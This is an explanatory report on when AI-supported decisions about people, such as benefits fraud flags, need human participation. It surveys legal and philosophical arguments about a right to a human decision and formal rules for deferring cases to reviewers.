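# Which AI-supported decisions need human participation, and how much

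## Five problems that may call for a person, and the ways a person can take part

Banks, employers, hospitals, police forces and welfare offices now use artificial intelligence (AI) to make decisions about people or to help staff make them. An AI-supported decision is a decision about a person or group in which an AI system's output settles or shapes the result. If it takes effect with no meaningful human involvement, it is a solely automated decision. Governments mostly avoid solely automated decisions. In *When Is a Decision Automated?*, Palmiotto (2024) found that the systems used in European migration and asylum usually sort, score or inform, and an official takes the last step. Much of the dispute is about what that official is for, and whether some decisions need more human participation than others. Human participation here means any part a person plays, whether deciding, approving,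 reviewing, supervising or hearing an appeal.

Suppose a benefits office uses software that compares claimants' files with wage and tax records, gives each claimant a fraud score, and stops payments to anyone whose score passes a set level. One claimant, a mother of two, finds on the first of the month that no money has arrived. A letter says she is suspected of fraud and must repay last year's benefits.

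Something close to this happened in Michigan, where the state unemployment agency's MIDAS system flagged people for fraud and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them never checked. When they didn't reply, the system began taking their wages and tax refunds, with no staff involved at any step. *Humans in the Loop*, a law review article by Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), reports that a later audit found 93% of those fraud findings wrong, compared with 44% where a person had reviewed the case. Even 44% is a terrible error rate, and the comparison is rough because the cases that staff reviewed may have differed from the rest.

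### Five problems in one case

The software may have the facts of the claimant's individual case wrong. Perhaps the wages belong to someone with the same name, or the lump sum in her account was an insurance payout that the program has no field for. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, call the wrong wages an incorrect feature value and the unrecorded payout neglected overruling evidence, meaning a true fact that would have reversed the decision if anyone had considered it. They add a less obvious ground for reversal, predictive multiplicity, in which several equally well-supported models disagree about the same person.

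Other parts of the decision are open value judgements, which have no correct answer for a machine to find. In the notation of Freiesleben and colleagues, the office stops the payments if *p(x)* > *τ*, where *p(x)* is the probability of fraud given the facts in the file and *τ* is a threshold the office has chosen. If *τ* is 0.8, almost one in five people just above the threshold are honest, even when the probabilities are perfectly accurate. Whether that is tolerable is an ethical question that more data will not settle. The office chooses *τ* once, before any claims arrive, so this judgement needs a person at the design stage but not necessarily in each case. Other value judgements arise in individual cases, such as whether a woman who reported a new job three weeks late, after a death in the family, had a good excuse. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled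 Systems* (2026) argues that no rule book can capture judgement of that sort.

Somebody also has to answer for the result. The problem is that nobody is answerable when the caseworker blames the computer, the office blames the supplier, and the supplier points out that the office set the threshold. Article 22 of the GDPR, the European data protection law, restricts solely automated decisions. Palmiotto names two worries behind it, the fear that officials will abdicate responsibility and a concern for human dignity.

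Even if the claimant knows exactly what went wrong, she may still have no way to contest it, because the letter gives no reasons and the phone line is a recording. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish contesting a decision from what computer scientists call recourse. Recourse takes the decision as valid and tells her what to change, such as reporting her income on time from now on. Contesting presumes that the decision may be mistaken, and she needs evidence of the mistake. Most technical work on explaining AI decisions has gone into recourse, which doesn't help her because the wages attributed to her were not hers.

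The last complaint, lack of humanity, can apply even if the software is right. Even if the claimant did hide income, the sum is correct, a named manager answers for the decision and a tribunal is ready to hear her, it may be that nobody able to understand what losing the rent money means for her took part in the decision. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, the philosopher Susienka (2026) argues that someone has to endorse a life-altering judgement for the particular person it affects, aware of what it will do to her life, and that an AI system cannot do this. She distinguishes this from the accountability problem, which is mostly about whom to blame for errors. Her main examples are judges and doctors, whose roles already tie them to the person in front of them. It is less obvious that a caseworker who has never met the claimant has any such tie to her.

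These five problems are a working list drawn from the literature. The list isn't settled, and its entries overlap. An appeal hearing, for example, also catches mistakes. Stakes are a separate scale that combines how bad a wrong decision would be, how hard it is to undo and how many people it affects. High stakes can make any of the five problems worse. The lack of reasons and of a human being matters much more when a false flag makes a claimant lose her flat than when she only has to make a phone call.

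### Gates and switches

The benefits office could involve a person at several points. A caseworker could decide each case herself and treat the fraud score as advice. The software could propose stopping the payments, but a reviewer would have to approve it first. (A reviewer is anyone who checks or decides a case in which an AI system has produced an output.) The office could send reviewers only some cases, typically the ones where the software is unsure, which is called deferral. A supervisor could watch the system run, with the power to stop it. Or the office could let the software decide and have a person hear appeals.

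People in different fields use the usual labels for these arrangements, "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", to mean different things. *Humanwashing* (2026) describes organisations offering "human in the loop" as a reassurance without saying what the human does. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) draws a sharper distinction. Involvement is constitutive, like a gate, if the process cannot produce a decision without the person's contribution. It is corrective, like a switch, if the process produces decisions by default and the person can step in to prevent or change them. A practical test for the benefits office is what happens when the reviewer is off sick. Her involvement is constitutive if the flagged claimants keep their money until she returns, and corrective if the payments stop anyway.

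An influential scale of automation from 2000 puts two arrangements one step apart: the computer acts if the human approves, and the computer acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time. Baum and Laux point out that this step gives the person a different kind of causal role, though the scale treats it as one more increment. Advice and sign-off are gates, as in the first arrangement, and supervision is a switch, as in the second. Partial review has a gate for the cases that the software defers and often neither a gate nor a switch for the others.

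Corrective involvement can also happen at different times. A supervisor can intervene before a decision takes effect, review past decisions and adjust the system for the future, or set limits in advance on what the system may do. Only the first can protect a claimant from a wrong decision the system has just made. Appeals don't fit neatly into these categories, because an appeal reverses one decision after it has already done some harm.

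*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) sorts the same arrangements differently, by how many real questions the person has to answer. A question is real if its answer can change the range of possible outputs. In "trivial monitoring", there are no real questions and the person can only halt the process. In an "endpoint action", the person answers one real question at the very end, and that answer becomes the output. "Involved interaction" is an open-ended exchange between person and machine. In the paper's example of a route planner, the driver can accept or reject a single route, choose among several, or work out the trip with the machine, starting with the departure time.

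By that count, a reviewer who can only approve or refuse is a trivial monitor, even though Baum and Laux would call her a gate. How much this matters depends on what follows a refusal. If the reviewer refuses to sign, the claimant's payments continue, which is what the claimant wants. But a first-time applicant gets no money if the process stops. A veto alone therefore helps people much more when a machine would take something away from them than when they need it to give them something.

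*AllotNet* (2026), a model for allocating humanitarian aid, builds on this asymmetry. Under its rules, the software may queue cases for human review but may not reject anyone on its own. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) examines designs that instead send uncertain predictions to a person, and warns that confident ones may get only a rubber stamp, which is approval by someone who does not examine the case or has no real power to change the result. A very confident prediction can still be wrong, for example if it is based on an incorrect wage record. Between 2015 and 2020, Britain's Home Office used a "visa streaming" tool that sorted applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. The risk level determined how closely officers looked at each application. Palmiotto recounts that the Home Office defended the tool by saying it only allocated applications and did not decide them.

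A gate does not guarantee a working reviewer either. Someone who clicks "approve" on every case is constitutive but, on Baum and Laux's account, not an overseer, and a well-prepared supervisor with a switch may protect people better. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a real decision-support tool for benefits. According to the official register, caseworkers have the final say. The register does not mention that, as a participant in the study noted, caseworkers may be short of time and may have to write a justification, which quality-assurance staff then check, if they override Avola's recommendation but not if they accept it.

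A reviewer can also lose her independence more subtly. Baum and Laux describe an intensive-care clinician who has worked with an early-warning system for so long that its models have reshaped her sense of which patients are in danger. She can still overrule the system, but it has partly shaped the judgment she uses to check it, so she may miss the same things it does.

### What the person is for

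A person's position in the process doesn't determine what she is supposed to accomplish there, and regulators rarely specify it. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a human in the loop might fill, not all of them admirable. The first two columns below summarise their list, and the third gives the problem each role could address, as inferred from their descriptions.

| Role | What the person does | Problem it could answer |
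|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fixes errors, adjusts for unusual circumstances, counters bias | Mistakes about the individual case; some open value judgements |
| Resilience | Takes over or shuts the system down when it malfunctions | Mistakes about the individual case, when one fault causes many |
| Justificatory | Gives reasons for the decision | No way to contest |
| Dignitary | Protects the dignity of the person affected | Lack of humanity |
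| Accountability | Carries legal or moral responsibility | Nobody answerable |
| Stand-in | Serves as proof that somebody did something | None |
| Friction | Slows the process down | None directly, though it leaves time to catch mistakes |
| Warm body | Keeps a human job in existence | None |
| Interface | Passes information between the system and the public | No way to contest, in part |

The table has no separate row for open value judgements. The closest is the second kind of correction, where the machine's answer is right in general but wrong in the particular case. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a program that estimates a treatment's risk by assuming that blood transfusions are available, when the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them.

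The accountability role can fail in a well-known way, when a person with no real influence over the result takes the blame for it and so shields the people who designed or bought the system. Researchers call such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples to protect what is behind it. If this happened at the benefits office, somebody would be answerable on paper, but the claimant would be no better off.

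The dignitary role is the most contested. On the strong reading, a human decision-maker shows respect simply by being human. Crootof and colleagues suggest that a weaker reading may be more palatable, in which the person makes the decision less degrading by doing something useful, such as supplying context or letting the claimant respond. If the weaker reading is correct, lack of humanity is not really a separate problem, and solving the other four would solve it too.

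Regulators who skip the question of roles tend to fall into what Crootof and colleagues call the MABA-MABA trap. The initials stand for "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The idea goes back to 1951, when Paul Fitts, writing about air traffic control, drew up two columns of what humans and machines each excel in. Machines got repetitive and routine work, and humans got improvising. The obvious next move is to note what the machine lacks and add a person to supply it. (The machine column has grown a good deal since 1951, so a person added to fill a gap may outlast the gap.)

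A person and a machine working together form a new system with its own faults, so it may not have the strengths of both. The machine may work too fast for the person to make an informed choice, or the person's prejudices may undo the machine's consistency. Monitoring also requires long periods of vigilance, which people are bad at, and encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Crootof and colleagues use the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 to show how the parts interact. Staff took actions that uncovered the reactor core, but they were responding to instruments that showed an open valve as closed, and no instrument showed whether water covered the core.

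A benefits office can repeat this on a small scale. It hires a reviewer because people understand context, then shows her a fraud score and the mistaken wage record that produced it. She has ten minutes and no phone number for the claimant, so she can't do any of the things she does better than the system.

### Three versions of a right to a human decision

So far, this report has treated human participation as something an institution chooses to provide, but a claimant might instead be entitled to it. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, observed that European law had embraced such a right and that American law was moving the same way, though no jurisdiction had defined it precisely. *The right to human decision*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that governments with jurisdiction over most of the world's population have endorsed such a right, and sorts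 the proposals into three kinds.

A right to contest lets the claimant take the machine's decision to a human reviewer afterwards. It costs the least to run because most people never use it, which is also its weakness. The claimant has to know that a decision exists, and in Michigan the notices went to mailboxes that many people never opened. A right to opt out lets her ask for a human decision-maker from the start, but she has to know to ask, and she might end up in a slower queue. A right to exclude machines bars them from a whole kind of decision and requires nothing of her. *AllotNet*'s ban on machine rejections is a narrow example. One official who took part in *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of the British public sector, went much further and thought that AI should for now have no part in any decision affecting benefits payments or claims.

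All three versions assume that people can tell a human decision from a machine's, but *The right to human decision* questions whether they always can. If the claimant opts out and her caseworker then sees the fraud score at the top of her file, it is hard to say whether the decision was a human's or a machine's.

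## Arguments for and against reserving some decisions for people

Any right to a human decision needs a reason for preferring a person even when a machine could do the job at least as well. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought he had one. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning whatever the user typed into a question, and it disturbed him that some psychiatrists saw it as a step towards automated therapy. Another computer scientist, John McCarthy, had asked what a judge knows that nobody could tell a computer, and his own answer was "nothing". In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum called the question an obscenity.

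### Skill and the choice of goals

Weizenbaum argues, roughly, that people ought not to give computers tasks that depend on respect and understanding between people, such as judging and psychotherapy. He holds that this understanding comes from having lived a human life, which no computer has done. Because his conclusion is about what people ought to do, a more capable program wouldn't change it.

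*Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (Moor, 1979) argues against reserving most decisions for people on principle. Moor wanted to avoid both "computerphilia and computerphobia", and he thought the answer depended largely on evidence about how well the computer decides and what happens when people let it. On this view, a hospital that rejected a more accurate diagnostic program on principle would owe an explanation to the patients it then misdiagnosed. Moor's one exception was that computers should never choose human goals and values.

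The exception makes sense because competence means doing well by some standard. Someone at the benefits office has to set the fraud threshold before anyone can test how well the software performs.

A later essay about the paper, *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, objects that people cannot keep the choice of values to themselves, because values are intertwined with the computer's decisions. In Susienka's example, a bank builds a credit model that turns away many safe borrowers to keep out a few risky ones, because someone at the bank cares more about bad loans than about accuracy. The applicant sees only a score, which looks like a neutral measurement. A model that learns from past loans can also pick up preferences that nobody at the bank chose.

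The line between setting goals and pursuing them is less clear than Moor's argument requires. Still, people can look for the value choices built into a system, decide whether to keep them, and check again when the system changes.

### Bearing the moral weight

Susienka gives Weizenbaum's conviction a form that is easier to check. Her argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone who faces a life-altering decision deserves recognition respect from those responsible for it.
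2. Showing that respect takes a moral agent who endorses the decision for this particular person, knowing what it will do to her life.
3. An AI system cannot do this.
4. So if an AI system makes a life-altering decision and no person takes it on, the decision degrades the dignity of the person it affects, even if it is correct.

In 1977 the philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished recognition respect, which people deserve simply because they are persons, from the esteem they earn through their conduct or skill. A burglar awaiting sentence may have earned no esteem, but the judge still has to treat him as someone whose life matters as much as her own. Susienka calls the judge's part in this "bearing the moral weight", which includes facing the consequences of the choice and being affected by them. She thinks something has gone wrong with a judge who is unmoved by imposing a life sentence.

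In support of the third premise, she says that AI systems lack self-consciousness, emotion, human embodiment and the vulnerability that people share. Changes in technology could weaken this premise more easily than the others, but she also argues that even if an AI system could bear the weight, it would not stand in the relationships that give a doctor duties to a patient or a judge duties to a defendant.

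Susienka also thinks that the person who hands over the decision loses something. A judge who has to impose the law on a defendant in front of her must repeatedly consider whether the law is good. She has less occasion to do so if she only passes on a machine's sentence. Susienka borrows the phrase "effective responsibility" from the American philosopher John Dewey, who used it for people's sense that they have a real part in running their society. She fears that officials and citizens who stop making hard decisions will lose both that sense and the abilities that go with it, which she considers damage to their own dignity.

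This second claim is partly a prediction, and it could be wrong. A judge who leaves parking fines to a machine might spend the time she saves on sentencing, and so get more practice at serious decisions. The claim is more plausible if the machine makes the serious decisions.

But an official at the benefits office who signs forty orders an hour to stop payments, and never opens a file, bears no moral weight by Susienka's second premise. He can't endorse the decision for a particular claimant because he knows nothing about her. She gets no more recognition from him than she would from the software, so a law that required his signature would not give her what the argument says she deserves. Susienka would probably agree, since she says that merely reporting an AI system's conclusion falls short and doubts that people with the power to override a system would use it often.

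The official could have read the file and had a duty to, so there is at least somebody who wronged the claimant. One might defend the official's role on that ground, but the complaint is then about who answers for neglect rather than a lack of humanity.

Huq goes further and suggests that dealing with a human decision-maker can itself be an indignity. In mass systems such as welfare and criminal justice, a powerful stranger looks over a person's failings, ranks her quickly and perhaps takes a dislike to her. A machine that doesn't judge her character may be easier to bear. Huq offers this as a possibility that depends on the facts, and surveys and experiments are needed to find out how people feel about it.

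The remaining argument supports reserving only a few decisions and giving people enough time to make them. If proper attention takes an hour per case, an office that makes ten thousand decisions a month needs more than sixty full-time officials who do nothing else. Susienka leaves the choice of cases to public deliberation, and expects the reserved decisions to concern liberty, health and close relationships. She also wouldn't force a human judge on someone who prefers a machine, for instance because human judges have a history of treating people like them unfairly.

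### Judges who could stand trial

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) make another argument for human judges in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*. They hold that in a democracy, the people who judge should be open to judgement themselves, by the same process and with the same consequences. Under this ideal, which they call role-reversibility, judges reach each verdict knowing they might have been the defendant, and punishment becomes something that citizens do to themselves as a body. Their model is the criminal jury, whose members come from the same public as the accused. AI judges would violate the ideal because they can't go to prison, even if their verdicts were better in every measurable way.

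Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility is a formal ideal in the service of more substantive ends. Presumably one of them is to stop judges from being careless or cruel with punishments they will never face. A democracy with human judges needs role-reversibility to get those ends, he argues, but one with AI judges might get them in another way. (He isn't a defender of AI judges. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024) he offers a different argument against them.)

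The reply works if role-reversibility is a safeguard against bad judging, because a better safeguard could then replace it. But Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think role-reversibility is part of what self-rule means. If they are right, nothing can replace it, just as a wise and kind king is no substitute for a vote.

On the second reading, human visa officers usually fail the test too, because they are citizens of the country concerned and could not be refused a visa to it. A benefits caseworker passes, because she could lose her job and have to claim benefits herself. Either most immigration decisions are already illegitimate, or the ideal applies only where the person deciding and the person affected belong to the same public, as in a criminal trial.

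In a follow-up, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) connect role-reversibility with mercy. A judge who can imagine herself as the defendant can be merciful. They consider mercy central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. Mercy is a departure from the rule, so an office that programmed its software to halve every penalty for first offenders would only be making the rule milder.

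Huq objects that mercy is a poor basis for a right, because nobody is entitled to it. He also notes that mercy has become scarce in criminal justice, where it fits most naturally. His objection works against a defendant who demands a human judge in the hope of mercy. It is weaker against the claim that a legal system should keep some room for mercy, since a government can have good reason to provide something no individual has a right to.

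### Individual facts and statistical classes

In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), the computer scientist Reuben Binns defends human involvement on the ground of individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own facts rather than generalise from other cases. The argument is that some decisions call for individual justice, and these need a human because a statistical model necessarily treats a person as one of a class of similar people, while a human can notice facts that set her apart from the class. Susienka similarly says that a person deserves a judgement about her own case rather than a report about people who resemble her, and that probabilities give no information about an individual.

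That last remark is too strong. A patient who is told that nine in ten people with her condition recover learns something about her own prospects, and her doctor would be wrong to withhold it. Huq also points out that people generalise all the time when they make decisions, and that a machine need not be limited to population statistics. Vaccination rules for schoolchildren and seat-belt laws ignore individual differences, and few people think this wrongs anyone.

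But Huq finds one setting where the difference matters, which he explains with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver shows a blue screen 90% of the time. Because of those odds, its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue. A friend walks past and sees that it is blue. If the screen had been red, the friend would have seen that, but the owner would still have believed it was blue. Only the friend's belief is sensitive to the truth, even though the owner's 90% chance of being right may be better than that of many eyewitnesses.

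Huq concludes that statistical evidence can be good enough for predicting, for example, whether a defendant will turn up for trial, and still be a bad basis for blaming someone for a past act. If an authority punishes people because of the class they fall into, obeying the rules does not protect them, so the punishment does not deter. He considers this a weak argument for a right to a human decision, because deterrence is the state's interest and most government uses of machine learning are predictions.

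The benefits case looks different because an accusation of fraud concerns something the claimant has already done or not done, and Huq thinks sensitivity matters for findings of that kind. The claimant also has an interest in whether her honesty affects the outcome, which it doesn't if the software flags everyone whose file resembles hers. But she needs evidence about herself, and a person is only one way of getting it. Software that checked her payslips would provide some, while a reviewer who saw only the fraud score would provide none.

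Some decisions also require judging how a rule applies to the facts. In *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* (2019), Crootof argues that human judges take context into account when they apply a rule, while programmers have to settle the context beforehand, perhaps years earlier and in another place. Even New York's speed limits proved ambiguous when different groups of programmers had to turn them into code. She adds that putting a rule into software gives it a new kind of permanence, so the law may stop adapting as social norms change.

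The case for human judges also has weak points. Crootof cites a study of juvenile courts in Louisiana that found longer sentences in the week after the state university's football team lost unexpectedly. Her account of what AI cannot do describes the systems of 2019, which she calls "brittle". A current language model can read the letter from the woman who reported her new job three weeks late after a death in the family, and give a reasoned view on whether she has a good excuse. The argument from individual justice was partly about skill, and that part gets weaker as the systems improve. Moor's exception still applies to the question of who should set the standard for a good excuse.

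### Having someone to answer for the decision

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" for situations where a learning machine does harm and no one can fairly be blamed, because neither its maker nor its user could foresee or control what it would do. This suggests an argument for having a person make decisions that could harm someone. Somebody ought to answer for such harm, but it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they could control, and when a machine decides alone, perhaps nobody had that control.

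The conclusion follows only if including a person in the process gives that person control, and often it doesn't. Madeleine Clare Elish, who coined the phrase "moral crumple zone", studied accidents in which blame fell on the nearest human operator. One was the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions for which years of automated flight had given them little practice. The crew did make mistakes, but attributing the crash to pilot error leaves out the people who designed the arrangement that made those mistakes likely.

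Chiodo and colleagues point out that an arrangement with a human in the loop can fail for technical reasons outside the human's control. They want the law to assign responsibility according to how much the arrangement lets the person do. They also report an unavoidable trade-off between attributing legal responsibility and explaining technically how a result came about.

A legislature could close the responsibility gap more simply by making the benefits office compensate every claimant whose payments it wrongly stops, whether a person or the software made the mistake. The office would then be accountable for the decision even without a reviewer, and it would have a reason to fix its software. The argument from responsibility gaps therefore supports having an accountable institution, and perhaps a named manager, but it supports having a reviewer in each case only if she can see the evidence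 and has the time and authority to change the result.

### Huq's case against a general right

The arguments so far concern particular kinds of decision. Huq asks whether anything could justify a general right to a human decision for anyone whom the state coerces or refuses a benefit. Engineers choose a system's training data and goals, so every machine decision already has some human involvement, and a right to human involvement alone would add nothing. Huq therefore argues that the right must require human judgement after the machine has classified the person. He examines four possible justifications for such a right and rejects them all.

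The first is accuracy, since everyone would have a reason to want a human decision if people made fewer mistakes than machines. Huq thinks the evidence generally favors machines on tasks that both can do. He cites an estimate by Richard Berk and colleagues that relying on a model's forecasts at domestic violence arraignments could cut the share of released defendants who reoffend from 20% to 10%. He takes racial disparities in errors seriously, but returning to human decisions doesn't fix them, because human errors can be just as uneven.

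The interests of the person affected are a better reason to reserve decisions for people, and Huq spends the most time on them. That person may want to take part in the decision for its own sake. Huq replies that the law rarely protects participation on that ground. He says the wish to deal with a human being currently looks like "little more than an aesthetic preference" and may be a habit that the next generation won't share.

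A human reviewer may also have information that the machine lacks. Huq discusses data scientist Cathy O'Neil's account of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. Her case makes a right to human review appealing.

Huq has two main replies. The first is that reviewers also introduce errors. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines, in effect a very simple algorithm, advisory rather than binding. Differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places. The second is that people the system rightly refused also ask for review, hoping for a lenient or gullible reviewer. Huq calls them Elizabeth Taylors, in contrast to the Catherine Taylors, whom the system wrongly refused.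 Wealth and education may be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case, and the reviewer can't easily tell an honest story from a false one.

Suppose, for illustration, that an office refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly. Sixty of the wrongly refused people appeal, and so do 300 of the rightly refused. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time grants 48 deserving claims and 60 undeserving ones, so wrong decisions rise from 100 to 112. If she is right 85% of the time, they fall from 100 to 94.

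Counting errors this way assumes that they are all equally bad. In the first version, review gets 48 families help they were entitled to, but it also leads to 60 payments that should not have gone out. Leaving aside its running costs, review is worth having if wrongly refusing a family is more than 1.25 times as bad as wrongly paying one. Many people would say it is far worse. Huq is right that wrongful payments do harm too, since the money might have gone to somebody in need, but how the two harms compare is a value judgement.

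Huq writes that the concern should be the overall mix of wrong decisions and not one person's case. Someone who believes in individual rights may answer that fewer errors in other people's cases don't resolve Taylor's complaint about her own. Huq would point out that we accept some wrongful convictions even in criminal trials. But a convicted person can appeal whether or not appeals reduce the total number of errors.

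Huq also worries that correcting cases one at a time leaves a bad system in place, and he would rather spend the money on audits. That is a fair point about spending, but an auditor needs to know which decisions were wrong, and in a case like Taylor's, someone has to investigate to find out. Huq allows that individual reviews might help diagnose wider faults.

The third justification is that the state should have reasons for what it does and should treat people as individuals. On reasons, Huq answers that officials often act without stating any, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear a case, and that the reasons behind a machine's decision do exist but were built in at the design stage. That answer does little for a claimant who wants to know why her money stopped, though it may satisfy a lawyer who worries about arbitrary power. On treating people as individuals, Huq gives the same reply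 about generalisation and screensavers.

Huq's last group of justifications concerns wider effects. Human involvement slows the state down, which matters most when the state uses lethal force. It might also keep officials from trusting machines too much, limit the power that comes with large stores of data, and leave the law room to change. Huq accepts several of these worries, but he doubts that scattered individuals who may or may not exercise a right are a good defence against any of them. He prefers audits and direct limits on concentrated power.

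Huq still considers machines unsuitable for many decisions, including those where there is too little data, where nobody can define what the system should predict, or where there is an ethical component, as in much of what courts do. His position here is close to Moor's. For other decisions, he suggests that people might be better off with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, meaning one that uses sound data and respects due process, privacy and equality.

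### Better decisions, and people around the loop

In *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), an essay for The Regulatory Review, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese argues that the comparison should be between real people and real machines. If machines do better on the relevant measures, there is, in his view, at least a presumption against a right to a human decision. He thinks people may one day demand a right to a machine's decision, particularly where human decisions are perfunctory or take years. As evidence that people can be content without a human, he cites eBay, where customers who have used the automated tool for settling disputes are more likely to return than customers who never had a dispute.

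The eBay case shows that automated decisions need not alienate people. But it is weak evidence about governments, because the sums on eBay are usually small and an unhappy customer can shop elsewhere, while a benefits claimant cannot go to another benefits office. A right to a better decision also depends on what counts as better, and a claimant, a taxpayer and a minister may disagree about that. Coglianese grants that people may still have to make fundamental value choices, and deciding what counts as better looks like one of them.

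Lawmakers have mostly insisted more firmly on a human as the stakes rise. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, calls this a puzzle because she sees significant evidence that automation works well in high-stakes fields such as health care and transport. The pattern is less puzzling if lawmakers want something besides accuracy. On Susienka's account, for instance, the need for a person grows with the gravity of the decision and doesn't depend on the machine's error rate. But lawmakers who ask for a human in order to reduce mistakes need evidence that the human reduces them.

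Jeremias Adams-Prassl, a law professor at Oxford, agrees with the critics about the general right but not about what should replace it. In *Should we ban automated decisions?* (2025), he argues that a single rule for consumer finance, health care, public services and employment is bound to be too vague or too detailed. He draws on the MABA-MABA trap described by Crootof and colleagues to argue that adding a person can make things worse. His later paper, *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026), examines the European right's aims, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that the right has achieved none of them.

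Instead of the general right, he would ban automation for a few specific decisions, such as firing a worker, and otherwise involve people at three other points. The people a system will affect would help shape it in advance ("before the loop"). Individuals could challenge decisions about themselves ("after the loop"), and somebody would regularly review the effects of the whole system ("above the loop").

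At the benefits office, claimants' representatives might have a say in the fraud threshold before the software runs. A claimant who lost her payments could have a person reconsider her case, and an outside body might check each year how many accusations were false. An overworked reviewer in the middle of the process does all three jobs badly. Giving representatives a say in the threshold also puts Moor's exception into practice, since it lets the people affected help choose the goals.

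The proposal also has gaps. Adams-Prassl and his colleagues first developed it for employment, where unions can represent workers, but benefits claimants often have no comparable body. Review after the loop will attract people like Huq's Elizabeth Taylor as well as those it is meant for. A claimant could have all three protections and still find that nobody considered what losing the rent money would mean for her before the payments stopped. If that is a wrong in itself, only banning automation of that decision, or requiring an attentive person to approve it before it takes effect, would prevent it.

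### Which problems the arguments reach

The table compares each argument, assuming it succeeds, with the five problems. Only the arguments about lack of humanity imply that a person must make or endorse the decision no matter how good the machine becomes. An institution might address the other problems through better software, legal liability, appeals, or having people set the system's goals.

| Argument | Problem it reaches | What it asks of people |
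|---|---|---|
| Weizenbaum: some tasks need human understanding | Lack of humanity | Decide the case |
| Moor: people should choose the goals | Open value judgements, at the design stage | Set the system's aims and revisit them |
| Susienka: someone must bear the moral weight | Lack of humanity | Study the case and endorse the result |
| Brennan-Marquez and Henderson: role-reversibility | Lack of humanity; with mercy, some open value judgements | Decide while living under the same law |
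| Binns: individual justice | Mistakes about the individual case; open value judgements within it | Look for facts that the system misses |
| Responsibility gaps | Nobody answerable | Answer for results they can control |
| Giving reasons, which Huq rejects as a basis for a right | Mistakes about the individual case; no way to contest | Hear the claimant, with power to change the result |
| Coglianese: a right to a better decision | Mistakes about the individual case | Test and audit the system |
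| Adams-Prassl: people before, after and above the loop | Open value judgements; no way to contest; mistakes, including repeated ones | Help to design the system, hear challenges and review its effects |

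## Formal models of when a case should go to a person

An office that doesn't have time to review every case closely has to choose which cases a person will see. In 1970, C. K. Chow published a rule for a similar choice in pattern recognition. His rule concerns a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, with a "reject option" that lets it hand over a case instead of deciding it.

The rule sets the penalty for a mistake at 1 and the penalty for handing a case to a person at *c*. If the classifier decides alone, its expected penalty equals its chance of being wrong, so it should hand over the case whenever that chance is greater than *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses *c* = 0.2 as an example. With that value, the software at the benefits office would stop a claimant's payments if the probability of fraud was above 0.8, continue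 them if it was below 0.2, and leave everything in between to a caseworker.

Chow's rule catches cases where the evidence is ambiguous. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes these from novel cases, which are unlike anything in the data the classifier learned from. A claimant paid by a foreign employer might be a novel case. The classifier may give a wrong answer about her with high confidence, so the office needs a separate check for unfamiliar cases.

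### The review rule

Chow's *c* covers everything that handing over a case might cost, including the mistakes that the person then makes. It helps to separate these. Let *p* be the machine's chance of error on a case, *h* the chance of error after human review, *L* the loss from an error and *r* the cost of the review. The expected loss is *pL* without review and *hL* + *r* with it, so review pays when

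*L*(*p* − *h*) > *r*.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) derives the same condition in different notation for software that reads invoices and bank statements.

Suppose the benefits software is about to stop a claimant's payments, and the probability *p* that this is a mistake (not the probability of fraud) is 10%. A caseworker's review costs 40 euros. The table shows the effect of review for two sizes of loss and three reviewer error rates.

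| Loss from an error (*L*) | Error after review (*h*) | Gain from review, *L*(*p* − *h*) | Gain minus the 40-euro cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 euros | 6% | 80 | 40 |
| 2,000 euros | 9% | 20 | −20 |
| 2,000 euros | 11% | −20 | −60 |
| 20,000 euros | 9% | 200 | 160 |
| 20,000 euros | 11% | −200 | −240 |

A reviewer who lowers the error rate to 9% is worth her cost when a mistake costs 20,000 euros, but not when it costs 2,000. A reviewer who raises the error rate to 11% does harm in both cases, and ten times as much when a mistake costs 20,000 euros.

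Dividing the rule by *L* shows why. Review is worthwhile when *p* > *h* + *r*/*L*. As the stakes rise, *r*/*L* shrinks towards zero, so the cost of the caseworker's time stops mattering, but her error rate, *h*, stays the same. High stakes therefore justify review only if the reviewer improves the result or human participation has some value of its own, so a scale that assigned human involvement by stakes alone would be incomplete.

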